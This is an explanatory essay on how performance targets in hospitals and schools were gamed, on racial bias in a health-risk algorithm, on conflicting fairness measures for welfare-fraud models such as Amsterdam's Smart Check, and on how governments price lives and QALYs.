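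Scotland's figures were misleading for a different reason. Its published statistics left out patients who had deferred treatment, had low clinical priority or needed highly specialised care. In December 2002 almost 109,000 people were waiting, but the count without these groups was under 79,000. On the published figures, Scotland met its guarantee that nobody would wait more than 12 months, but *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) shows that it would have missed the guarantee under English rules. The published figures also made England look worse than Scotland for waits of over six months, but the fuller data showed the reverse for most of the period. Comparable data show that England's targets policy reduced the share of patients waiting over six months by about 20 per cent and the share waiting over a year by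 about 60 per cent.

Hospital lists are still an imperfect record of who needs care. *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), a report by England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, examines the risk to patients who "drop off" worklists in the electronic referral system. A count of patients who leave a list cannot alone show whether a manager, a clerk or a computer was responsible.

### What a spike at the limit means

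Targets with a sharp cut-off often produce bunching, in which an unusually large number of cases only just meet the target. Bunching shows that people are responding to the target, but it does not show how they are responding.

In some English ambulance services, the number of recorded response times jumped at the eight-minute limit and dropped sharply just after it. Response times should become gradually less common as they get longer, with about as many calls taking just over eight minutes as just under. A crew in traffic has little control over whether it arrives a few seconds before or after the limit, so the most likely explanation is that someone changed the times. Bevan and Hood report that inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of ambulance services.

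Ambulance services had other ways to improve their response-time figures. The share of emergency calls they classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent, and they could set different starting points for the clock. Some allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. If so, they improved their figures without falsifying any times, by selecting easier cases at the expense of rural patients.

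Emergency departments had a smaller spike at four hours. It is weaker evidence of false reporting because staff can control when a patient leaves, for example by bringing a test forward or deciding sooner whether to admit someone. Hospitals also used less welcome methods. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, and others brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring performance.

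Surveys of patients give a rough check on the official figures. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, though a 19-point gap is large. The survey figure had been 69 per cent two years earlier, so patients also noticed an improvement.

Waits for routine operations did not bunch at the limit. Propper and colleagues suggest that hospitals had little reason to let patients wait until just before the limit because it was falling, and a patient who had waited that long late in the financial year would soon breach the next, lower limit.

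### An arbitrary limit that saved lives

From December 2004, English emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98 per cent of patients within four hours of arrival. The government lowered the target to 95 per cent in 2010. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid a fine of about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment it received for treating one.

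The four-hour target applied to every hospital at once, and no systematic data on waits existed from before it, so researchers had no comparison group. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, instead used the spike in departures just before four hours. To estimate when patients would have left without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to the number leaving at each point, excluding departures between 180 and 400 minutes after arrival, and extended the curve across that gap. They required the number of extra patients just before four hours, relative to the curve, to match the number missing afterwards. By this estimate, patients whom the target moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner on average. The average reduction was 21 minutes across all patients in the 180-to-400-minute window and seven minutes across all emergency patients.

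The harder task was to find out whether leaving sooner changed the chance of dying. Patients with long stays tend to be sicker, so moving some of them to the early side of the limit should raise the death rate there even if the move itself does nothing. Gruber and colleagues therefore calculated

expected death rate = *ρd*₁ + (1 − *ρ*)*d*₂

where *ρ* is the share of patients on the early side who would have left before four hours anyway, *d*₁ is their death rate without the target, and *d*₂ is the death rate without the target among those whom it hurried. Suppose that *ρ* is 60 per cent and the two death rates are 2 and 4 per cent. The expected rate is 2.8 per cent. If only 2.4 per cent die, the target has reduced the death rate by 0.4 percentage points, or 14 per cent.

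The inputs in that example are invented, but the reduction is the one Gruber and colleagues found for deaths within 30 days. After a year, the effect was proportionally smaller, with mortality among affected patients falling from 9 to 8.7 per cent. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives*, a summary from the Institute for Fiscal Studies, reports that this implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012–13.

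Hospitals also gamed the target. A patient's chance of being admitted to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, yet the extra admissions led to no significant increase in procedures or time in hospital. Gruber and colleagues infer that hospitals admitted many of these patients mainly to meet the target. The admissions raised what the government paid hospitals for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Even counting that money, the cost per year of life saved was about $43,000, at the upper end of what the NHS normally accepts for a treatment.

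The extra admissions might also have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues compared groups of patients for whom the target changed waits and admissions by different amounts. Among people with more severe diagnoses, the target shortened waits by more but raised admissions by no more than usual, and it prevented more deaths. On days when the wards were crowded, the target led to fewer extra admissions but had much the same effect on waits, and it prevented about as many deaths as on quiet days. Both comparisons suggest that faster care saved lives, as does the finding that most of the reduction in deaths was among patients with conditions known to benefit from rapid treatment.

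A 14 per cent reduction is surprisingly large for such a small change in waiting time, and it depends mainly on the assumption that patients whom staff hurried would otherwise have fared like those who still stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in the share who had come by ambulance. The hurried patients had slightly worse medical histories, which would make the estimate too low. False departure times could produce a spike in recorded departures but not a fall in deaths, unless staff tended to falsify the times of patients who were less likely to die. The method also assumes that the target did not affect patients who left within three hours. Gruber and colleagues found no sign that these patients waited longer when others were close to the limit, although staff did divert effort from new arrivals who were likely to need a longer stay.

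### Pass marks and answer sheets in Chicago

American school targets often count the pupils who reach a pass mark. A teacher might have three pupils who would score 30, 57 and 85 against a pass mark of 60, and time to raise one pupil's score by five points. The pass rate would rise only if the teacher helped the pupil on 57. Under a target for the average score, the five points would count equally whichever pupil gained them.

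Chicago made test results much more important in 1996, and the federal No Child Left Behind Act later required every state to test pupils and rate schools. Neal and Schanzenbach (2007), in *Left Behind By Design*, examined fifth-graders' scores after each change. Pupils in the middle of the range improved in reading and mathematics. The weakest pupils did not, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed. Neal and Schanzenbach conclude that the choice of pass mark determines how much time teachers give to pupils of different abilities. They infer this from the scores, but one would expect it given the incentive. The gains in the middle may have been real, with teachers choosing to help the pupils who were easiest to raise to the pass mark.

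Other studies have found that schools shifted teaching away from untested subjects and placed more pupils in special education. In Chicago, the official results excluded many special education pupils, so a school could raise its average by reclassifying a weak pupil, much as a hospital could improve its figures by suspending a patient.

Some teachers simply cheated. Jacob and Levitt, in *Rotten Apples*, searched for cheating in the answers that Chicago pupils gave to every test question from 1993 to 2000. When a teacher alters answer sheets, the class's scores jump that year and then fall back, because the pupils have learned nothing extra. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by how much they gained and gave each one a score of

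*r*₁² + (1 − *r*₂)²

where *r*₁ is the class's rank for its gain this year and *r*₂ is the rank for the same pupils' gain the next year, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A class that ranks at 0.95 and then at 0.10 scores 1.71. If a good teacher achieves the same gain and the pupils then make average progress, the class scores only 1.15.

Jacob and Levitt also looked for suspicious answers, such as a run of identical responses from many pupils to hard questions near the end of a test. In honest classrooms, odd answers and odd changes in scores were largely unrelated, so finding both in one classroom was strong evidence of cheating. Using this method, they estimated that teachers or administrators cheated in at least 4 to 5 per cent of classrooms each year. After the 1996 reforms, cheating rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in others.

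The school system then let Jacob and Levitt check their method. In spring 2002, officials retested more than 100 classrooms under controlled conditions (Jacob and Levitt, 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*). Scores fell sharply in classes where the method had indicated likely cheating, while the other classes kept their gains.

Cheating on this scale could greatly raise one school's results but would not explain a large improvement across the city. In Jacob and Levitt's example of a suspect class, pupils appeared to make 1.7 years' progress in one year. If 5 per cent of classes gained an extra 0.7 years, the city's average would rise by only 0.035 years. However, their method detects mainly blatant cheating and would probably miss a teacher who gave pupils extra time.

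### When a crude target still helped

The four-hour limit succeeded although it was arbitrary and hospitals gamed it. One reason is that delay itself endangers some emergency patients, so shorter waits also protected their health. By contrast, a test score is only evidence of what a pupil knows, and a teacher can raise it by changing the pupil's answers without teaching anything.

Hospitals also had the means to improve. Health spending was rising, and managers knew years in advance how far the limit on waits for operations would fall, which gave them a reason to reorganise instead of looking for a quick fix. Because the schedule was fixed, English hospitals could not get an easier limit by holding back. Soviet planners, by contrast, tended to base next year's target on this year's output, so a factory director who did very well made his own job harder.

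Penalties made managers take the targets seriously. *Naming & Shaming* (Besley, Bevan and Burchardi, 2009) compared England with Wales, which after 2001 differed mainly in what happened to hospitals that failed. It found, as Propper and colleagues did, that the English regime shortened waits. But cheating in Chicago rose with the stakes, so strong penalties are safer where someone outside the organisation can check the results. Death records and supervised retests provided such a check, but most NHS waiting figures had no comparable one.

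Staff who still care about what a target omits can limit the damage, like the benefits officer who gives care half its proper weight. Propper and colleagues think NHS staff may have treated shorter waits as a shared mission, because almost everyone agreed the old waits were too long. Goodwill was not enough at the hospital that delayed follow-up eye appointments, where the neglected work was more urgent than some of the work that counted toward the target.

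A target's effect also depends on who is close to the limit. Severely ill patients were the most likely to stay beyond four hours, so hospitals trying to meet the emergency target directed extra effort towards the people who had the most to gain from it. In Chicago, the weakest pupils were too far below the pass mark for extra teaching to improve a school's figures, and they gained nothing.

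## Turning need, risk and fairness into variables an algorithm can use

A hospital manager with a waiting-time target still leaves doctors to judge which patients need help most. When a public body hands part of such a judgement to machine learning, the system's designers must choose, before training it, which decision it will inform, which outcome it will predict, which records it will learn from, and what counts as treating people fairly. Each of these choices can change who receives help or comes under suspicion, even if the software works as intended.

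The decision matters because a welfare office could search the same records for people who claim too much or for people who qualify but have never applied. Levy and colleagues cite Virginia Eubanks's observation that algorithms turned American debates about what people owe the poor into questions of efficiency, such as how to eliminate fraud.

Once an agency has picked the decision an algorithm will inform, it can still choose which outcome to predict. Santa Clara County's tool ranks homeless people by their forecast cost to public services, while other researchers have modelled housing assistance using the chance that a household will return to a shelter. The available records limit this choice, and they reflect what officials did as well as what people needed. Records of past investigations, for example, cover only the people whom someone chose to investigate.

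### A health programme that predicted cost

American health systems run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. Places are expensive, so software helps choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people in the United States each year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a widely used one in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*. They had rare access to the tool's inputs, predictions and objective, and to the patients' later health.

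Ideally, a programme would choose the patients who would benefit most, but that would require estimating how each person would fare with and without it. Health systems assumed instead that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. The manufacturer used total medical spending in the coming year as a proxy for need, because insurance claims record spending well. The algorithm did not use race as an input.

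The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score automatically became candidates for the programme. Primary care doctors received further information about patients above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them.

Black and White patients with the same score went on to have similar healthcare costs. In the top 5 per cent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

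The reason was that hospitals and doctors spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible causes, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the cause, an accurate forecast of spending understated how ill Black patients were.

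To measure the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it, until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. The share of Black patients among the automatic candidates rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used the patients' actual illnesses, which no programme can know in advance.

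In a more practical test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms that differed only in the outcome they predicted. They trained each one on two thirds of the data, again excluding race, and tested it on the rest. The results below describe the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each new score.

| Outcome predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
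|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of total cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. The group then accounted for about a quarter less of total spending, which matters if the programme is meant to save money. But total cost may be the wrong outcome to predict even for that purpose, because these programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care.

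Doctors corrected little of the problem. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have produced 29.2 per cent.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Changing the predicted outcome to an index of health and cost reduced this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Obermeyer and colleagues then began unpaid work with the company on a better measure for a future version of the algorithm.

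Since then, the US Department of Health and Human Services has adopted a rule (2024) requiring federally funded healthcare organisations to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. The duty starts from a tool's inputs, such as race, sex or age, but the fault in this case was in the outcome the tool predicted.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A patient who rarely sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses, and a count treats mild and severe conditions alike. The laboratory results make it unlikely that the racial gap came from the choice to count conditions, but they do not show which patients the programme would have helped most.

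### Several meanings of fair

Leaving race out of the inputs did not make the health algorithm fair. In *The Long Road to Fairer Algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) describe this approach, "fairness through unawareness", and several alternatives. One is demographic parity, under which each group receives favourable decisions at the same rate. US employment regulators use a looser version, the 80 per cent rule. If 25 per cent of female applicants receive job offers, and that is the highest rate of any group, at least 20 per cent of male applicants should receive them.

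Equality of opportunity compares only people who merit the favourable decision. A lender would satisfy it by approving the same percentage of reliable borrowers with a disability as of those without one. But some disabled people may be unable to repay a loan because employers discriminate against them, and this measure does not count that as unfair. Individual fairness requires similar decisions for similar people, so someone has to decide which people count as similar.

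Kusner and Loftus favour asking whether the decision would have been different had the same person belonged to another group. The answer depends on a model of what causes what. If religion affects someone's occupation, for example, changing the religion in the model may change the occupation too. Data alone usually cannot establish which causal model is right, so designers also need experiments and expert knowledge.

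### Why the measures conflict

Suppose a welfare office uses software to flag claims that may contain errors. Four quantities describe how it performs for a group of claimants:

- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the group's claims that contain errors
- the true positive rate, TPR, is the share of those claims that the software flags
- the precision, PPV, is the share of flagged claims that do contain errors
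- the false positive rate, FPR, is the share of correct claims that the software flags

Out of *N* claims, *pN* contain errors, and the software flags TPR × *pN* of them. For every flag that is right, (1 − PPV)/PPV flags are wrong, so the number of wrong flags is TPR × *pN* × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing this by the (1 − *p*)*N* correct claims gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and the same true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. This is true unless the software never flags a correct claim or never catches an error. The table shows two groups with 1,000 claims each.

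| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with errors | 500 | 200 |
| Claims with errors that the software flags | 300 | 120 |
| Correct claims that the software flags | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 10% |

Flagged claimants are equally likely to have made an error in both groups, and the software catches the same share of errors in each. But a claimant in group A who has made no error is four times as likely to be investigated as one in group B.

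Alexandra Chouldechova published this formula in 2017. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan had proved a related result for risk scores in 2016. Their three conditions were that a score imply the same level of risk in every group, that the average score of people who turn out to have the predicted outcome be the same in every group, and that the average score of people who do not have it also be the same in every group. No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the predictions are perfect.

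### What each way out gives up

The office can keep the first two measures equal and accept false positive rates of 40 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in the other group. It can defend this on the ground that every flag is equally reliable, but honest people in group A are then four times as likely to be flagged as honest people in the other group.

It can instead reduce group A's false positive rate to 10 per cent. If precision stays at 60 per cent, the software can catch only 75 of the group's 500 errors, or 15 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in group B. Whether this favours group A depends on what happens to people who are flagged. The lower rate spares many people an investigation, but if a flag led to extra medical care, most of the group's sick members would not receive it.

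Raising group B's false positive rate to 40 per cent would also make the rates equal. The software would wrongly flag 320 of the group's claims instead of 80, and its precision for the group would fall to 27 per cent. This would leave honest claimants in group B worse off without helping anyone in group A.

A lottery gives honest people in both groups the same chance of being checked. If the office checks 30 per cent of claims at random, the true and false positive rates are 30 per cent in both groups. Precision then equals the base rate, 50 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B, because the office ignores what it knows about which claims are likely to be wrong.

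Better prediction reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If precision rises to 90 per cent in both groups and the true positive rate stays at 60 per cent, the false positive rates fall to 6.7 and 1.7 per cent. Reaching that precision may require more personal data, and some outcomes cannot be predicted that accurately with any data.

An agency should also question the base rates. Recorded crime depends partly on where the police look, as Obermeyer and colleagues note, so the recorded difference between groups may be larger than the true one. In that case, correcting the records would reduce the conflict, but the agency would need evidence from outside its usual process. It can also make a wrong flag less harmful, for instance by telephoning a claimant before demanding bank statements, although the false positive rates would still differ.

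### Smart Check in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, software meant to choose fairly which welfare applications the city's investigators should examine. Investigators could demand bank records and visit homes, and more than half of their investigations found no wrongdoing. The city wanted fewer investigations and a higher share that found problems. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

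The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. They gave it 15 inputs, including applicants' assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy", a label the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes the tests for bias, and its figures for the original model show how much the results depend on the measure of bias used.

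| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of applicants not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. The figures imply base rates of about 47 per cent for Dutch applicants and 60 per cent for the others.

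The city chose to equalise wrong flags as a share of the whole group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It rejected the last measure as too narrowly focused on efficiency. The chosen measure equals (1 − *p*) × FPR, so equalising it does not equalise the risk to honest people. If the software wrongly flagged 8 per cent of everyone in groups A and B above, the false positive rate would be 16 per cent in group A and 10 per cent in group B.

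When the city tested the model in 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also checked its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The designers then reweighted the training data. Among applications worth investigating, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. Among the other applications, they did the reverse. This weakened the link in the data between being worth investigating and inputs associated with non-Western nationality. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

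However, the gap in wrong flags as a share of all flags grew, as did the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. Lighthouse Reports calls such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed, meaning that narrowing one gap always widens another. The formula rules out only equality on every measure at once. In the earlier example, raising precision to 90 per cent narrowed the gap in false positive rates and left the other two measures equal.

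### The objections and the pilot

Amsterdam's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, did not. City staff presented the plan to the council in the autumn of 2021, and in response to its comments they used fewer inputs and dropped age. In March 2022, before the first test for bias, the council called for an end to the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council wrote that using the algorithm was "disproportionate" because only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.

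Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the reweighting. He argued that equal treatment of migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, and that correcting this could hide unfairness to migrant women in particular postcodes. Each smaller group also has fewer cases, which makes a real difference harder to tell from chance.

In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the system in the Algorithm Register, explains that one employee checked each flag before a full investigation and another made the final decision on benefits. The model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and the share of flags that proved justified barely changed. The model was now 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch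 applicants than others.

Part of the failure came from the training data, in which more than half of the cases were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of the beneficiary population. Suppose a model catches 60 per cent of problem applications and wrongly flags 25 per cent of the rest. If half of all applications have problems, 71 per cent of its flags are correct, but if 7 per cent have problems, only 15 per cent are. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have raised the score at which the model flagged an application.

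The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. If the pilot had covered 800 women and 800 men and wrongly flagged 15 per cent of the women and 12.3 per cent of the men, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in nine. If both rates, and therefore the gap, were twice as large, this would happen only about one time in 65. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, but that meant exposing more applicants to a system that might discriminate. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts makes the general point that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened.

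Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced the end of the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Caseworkers took over again, with the biases the city had found in their decisions. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision". Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council replied that its members had always said the existing process was discriminatory. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter prepared for the city council in 2024, describes a plan to add random checks to those that staff make in response to warning signs, to learn whether bias plays a part. Random checks would also supply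 a sample of applicants whom nobody had suspected, which Smart Check's training data lacked.

The city's public account of the project is incomplete. The Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still contains the claims that the system treats groups more equally than the existing process and assesses applications better than staff. Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam* credits the Participation Council with "valuable input" but omits its call to stop the project.

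### Fairness as an objective or a constraint

Designers who have chosen a measure of fairness must still decide whether to make it a constraint or part of the objective. In *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments*, Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023) warn that designers may wrongly treat a value as one or the other, or leave it out altogether. They note that fairness is a particularly common value to model as a constraint.

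The difference can be large. Suppose an agency has three versions of a model.

| Version | Wrong decisions | Gap between groups, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 5 |
| Y | 110 | 1 |
| Z | 200 | 0.9 |

If the agency minimises wrong decisions and allows a gap of up to 1 point, it gets Y. If it allows only 0.95 points, it gets Z, which narrows the gap by a tenth of a point but adds 90 wrong decisions. If the gap is instead a weighted term in the objective, the agency would choose Z only if it gave each point a weight of more than 900 wrong decisions. With a weight of 2, it would choose X and leave a gap of 5 points, because narrowing it would add slightly too many wrong decisions.

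A constraint therefore suits a standard that the agency would almost never compromise, and a term in the objective suits a value that it is willing to trade off against others. Either can fail if the measure omits part of the value. A model that wrongly flagged 30 per cent of every group would satisfy Amsterdam's measure of fairness. The Participation Council objected to subjecting every applicant to the algorithm when so few committed fraud, and no adjustment between groups could resolve that objection. The Council wanted a constraint on whether the city could use such a system at all.

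Laufer and colleagues also observe that an optimisation takes the decision-maker and the available options as given. A model for setting fines, for example, may reduce a long official process to one variable, the amount in dollars. This avoids the question of who is in control and whether they should be.

### Choices that governments buy

Suppliers often make the policy choices in an algorithm's design. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that US agencies buy machine-learning systems as though they were ordinary equipment, and so leave the companies that design them to decide policy questions such as which data to use and whether to prefer false positives or false negatives.

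Their main example is COMPAS, software that Wisconsin courts used in sentencing to estimate the risk that a defendant would offend again. A defendant named Loomis challenged its use, partly over its treatment of gender. The state answered that COMPAS applied the same assessment to men and women and then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. The choice of comparison group can matter a great deal, since a woman whose risk is high compared with other women may be close to average among all offenders.

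The case reached Wisconsin's highest court, but no court could determine how the software used gender. In 2017 the US government's lawyer conceded that using gender in such assessments raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the Supreme Court not to take the case because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Court declined to hear it. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that Wisconsin had deliberated about the use of gender, and concluded that it had left the choice to the vendor.

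For a study, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public records requests about six algorithmic programmes to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied the algorithm and details of its development. Most of the agencies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how to judge its success.

The law helps to explain this. When a US agency makes policy, it generally has to give reasons and let the public take part. Purchasing is largely exempt from this, and usually only a losing bidder can challenge a contract. Mulligan and Bamberger propose that agencies treat the important design choices as policymaking, with expert advice and public participation. They also want software to show users which settings depend on value judgements, so people can contest them.

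Amsterdam built Smart Check itself and gave journalists several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so it ran Lighthouse Reports' tests on the records and shared the aggregate results. These revealed the effect on parents, which the city had not looked for. But this openness did not ensure that elected councillors controlled the project. They learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, after years of work. One councillor, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to vote.

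## How governments set exchange rates between values

Amsterdam had no official rate to guide its decision about how much accuracy to give up for fairness, but governments do publish rates for some other trade-offs. US agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death and, from 2008 until 2025, on the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide. They use such values in cost-benefit analysis, which converts a policy's good and bad effects into money and compares the totals. England limits what its health service will normally pay for an extra year of healthy life.

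### Every binding limit implies a price

A government that sets a limit instead of a weight still trades one value against another. Suppose a health service has £10 million and wants to produce as much health as it can, measured in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as one QALY, and a year in poor health counts as less. The service can buy all or part of any of four programmes.

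| Programme | Cost | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £4 million | 800 | £5,000 |
| B | £3 million | 300 | £10,000 |
| C | £3 million | 200 | £15,000 |
| D | £3 million | 120 | £25,000 |

The service will fund A, B and C. Another £1 million would let it start D and gain 40 QALYs, or one for every £25,000. The gain from loosening a limit, here the budget, by one unit is called the limit's shadow price. If the budget instead fell by £1 million, the service would cut part of C and lose about 67 QALYs, or one for every £15,000.

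Ministers could replace the budget with an instruction to fund any programme that costs less than £20,000 per QALY. Managers would again choose A, B and C, as they would at any price between £15,000 and £25,000. A limit has a shadow price only if it binds, meaning it restricts the choice. With £20 million, for example, the service could pay for all four programmes and would gain nothing from more money.

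A cap on unfairness works the same way. In the earlier example of three versions of a model, the agency that capped the gap between groups at 1 point chose version Y. It would have made the same choice with any weight between 2.5 and 900 wrong decisions per point, so we can infer very little from the cap about how much accuracy the agency would give up.

However, a limit can lead to a choice that no set of weights would produce. Suppose one plan scores 10 for health and 0 for the economy, another scores 0 and 10, and a compromise scores 4 on each. Maximising health while keeping the economy at 3 or above selects the compromise. No pair of weights would select it, because one of the extreme plans always has a higher weighted sum, even though neither beats the compromise on both counts.

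The difficulty disappears if the government can mix plans. Using each extreme plan in half the country might score 5 on both measures, which beats the compromise. The set of attainable outcomes is convex when every mixture of two attainable outcomes is also attainable. Every efficient policy then has the highest score, or ties for it, under some set of weights.

Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data*, study this case for a decision-maker who wants both profit and public welfare. The policies can involve chance, so they can be mixed. Raising the weight on welfare from 0 to 1 traces out all the efficient policies, and each further gain in welfare costs more profit than the last. They also show that some common fairness limits are equivalent to choosing a weight.

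### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount a group of people would together pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, the value is $10 million. Economists estimate it mainly from surveys and the extra wages workers receive for dangerous jobs. The value applies only to small changes in risk, and nobody uses it to decide how much to spend on rescuing a trapped miner.

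A safety rule that costs $100 million and averts ten deaths would pass a cost-benefit test if the government valued each life at $12 million, because its benefits would be $120 million. At $8 million a life, the benefits would be $80 million and the rule would fail. The choice between these two values matters only for rules whose cost per death averted falls between them, as this one's does at $10 million. A rule that averted 50 deaths at the same total cost would pass at either value.

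US agencies choose their own figures within guidance from the White House budget office. *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* (Hubbell and Krupnick, 2026) quotes EPA's 2024 announcement of a stricter limit on fine particles. EPA forecast up to 4,500 fewer early deaths in 2032 and up to $46 billion in net health benefits. That is roughly $10 million per death avoided, although the total also covers other effects such as lost workdays. The law often does not let an agency base a rule on such a comparison, but the agency still uses the figures to compare options and to defend its choice in public.

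### What England pays for a year of healthy life

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which new medicines the NHS in England should routinely fund, and the NHS must then pay for them, normally within three months. NICE's committees divide the extra cost of a medicine by the extra QALYs it provides. For a medicine that costs £60,000 more than existing treatment and adds two QALYs, the result is £30,000 per QALY, the top of NICE's standard range from 2004 until 2026.

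The bottom of that range was £20,000. According to the Department of Health and Social Care's *NICE cost effectiveness threshold regulations* (2025), the range reflected patterns in what NICE's committees had already decided, so an official weight began as a summary of past practice. NICE's manual instead bases the limit on the health that other patients lose when the NHS spends money on a new medicine, which is the shadow price of the NHS budget.

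In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) put this loss at about one QALY for every £13,000. If they are right, a medicine that costs £30,000 per QALY takes about 2.3 QALYs from other patients for each one it provides. They cite an estimate that the drugs the NHS funded between 2000 and 2020 caused a net loss of about 1.25 million QALYs.

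The price of a QALY also varies between patients. NICE applies a higher range, £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY, to medicines for ultra-rare diseases because companies find it hard to develop treatments and gather evidence for so few patients.

In December 2025 the UK agreed to pay more for new medicines in return for tariff-free access to the US market. The government then proposed to let ministers set NICE's threshold, which at the time only NICE's board could change. It argued that the threshold was a matter of public policy and should reflect industrial policy, growth and investment as well as health. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026) reports that 76 per cent of the 203 responses to the consultation opposed removing NICE's duty to consult on changes that follow from a minister's direction. The government went ahead without material changes. NICE's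 standard range is now £25,000 to £35,000, and NICE expects to recommend three to five more medicines a year, on top of about 70.

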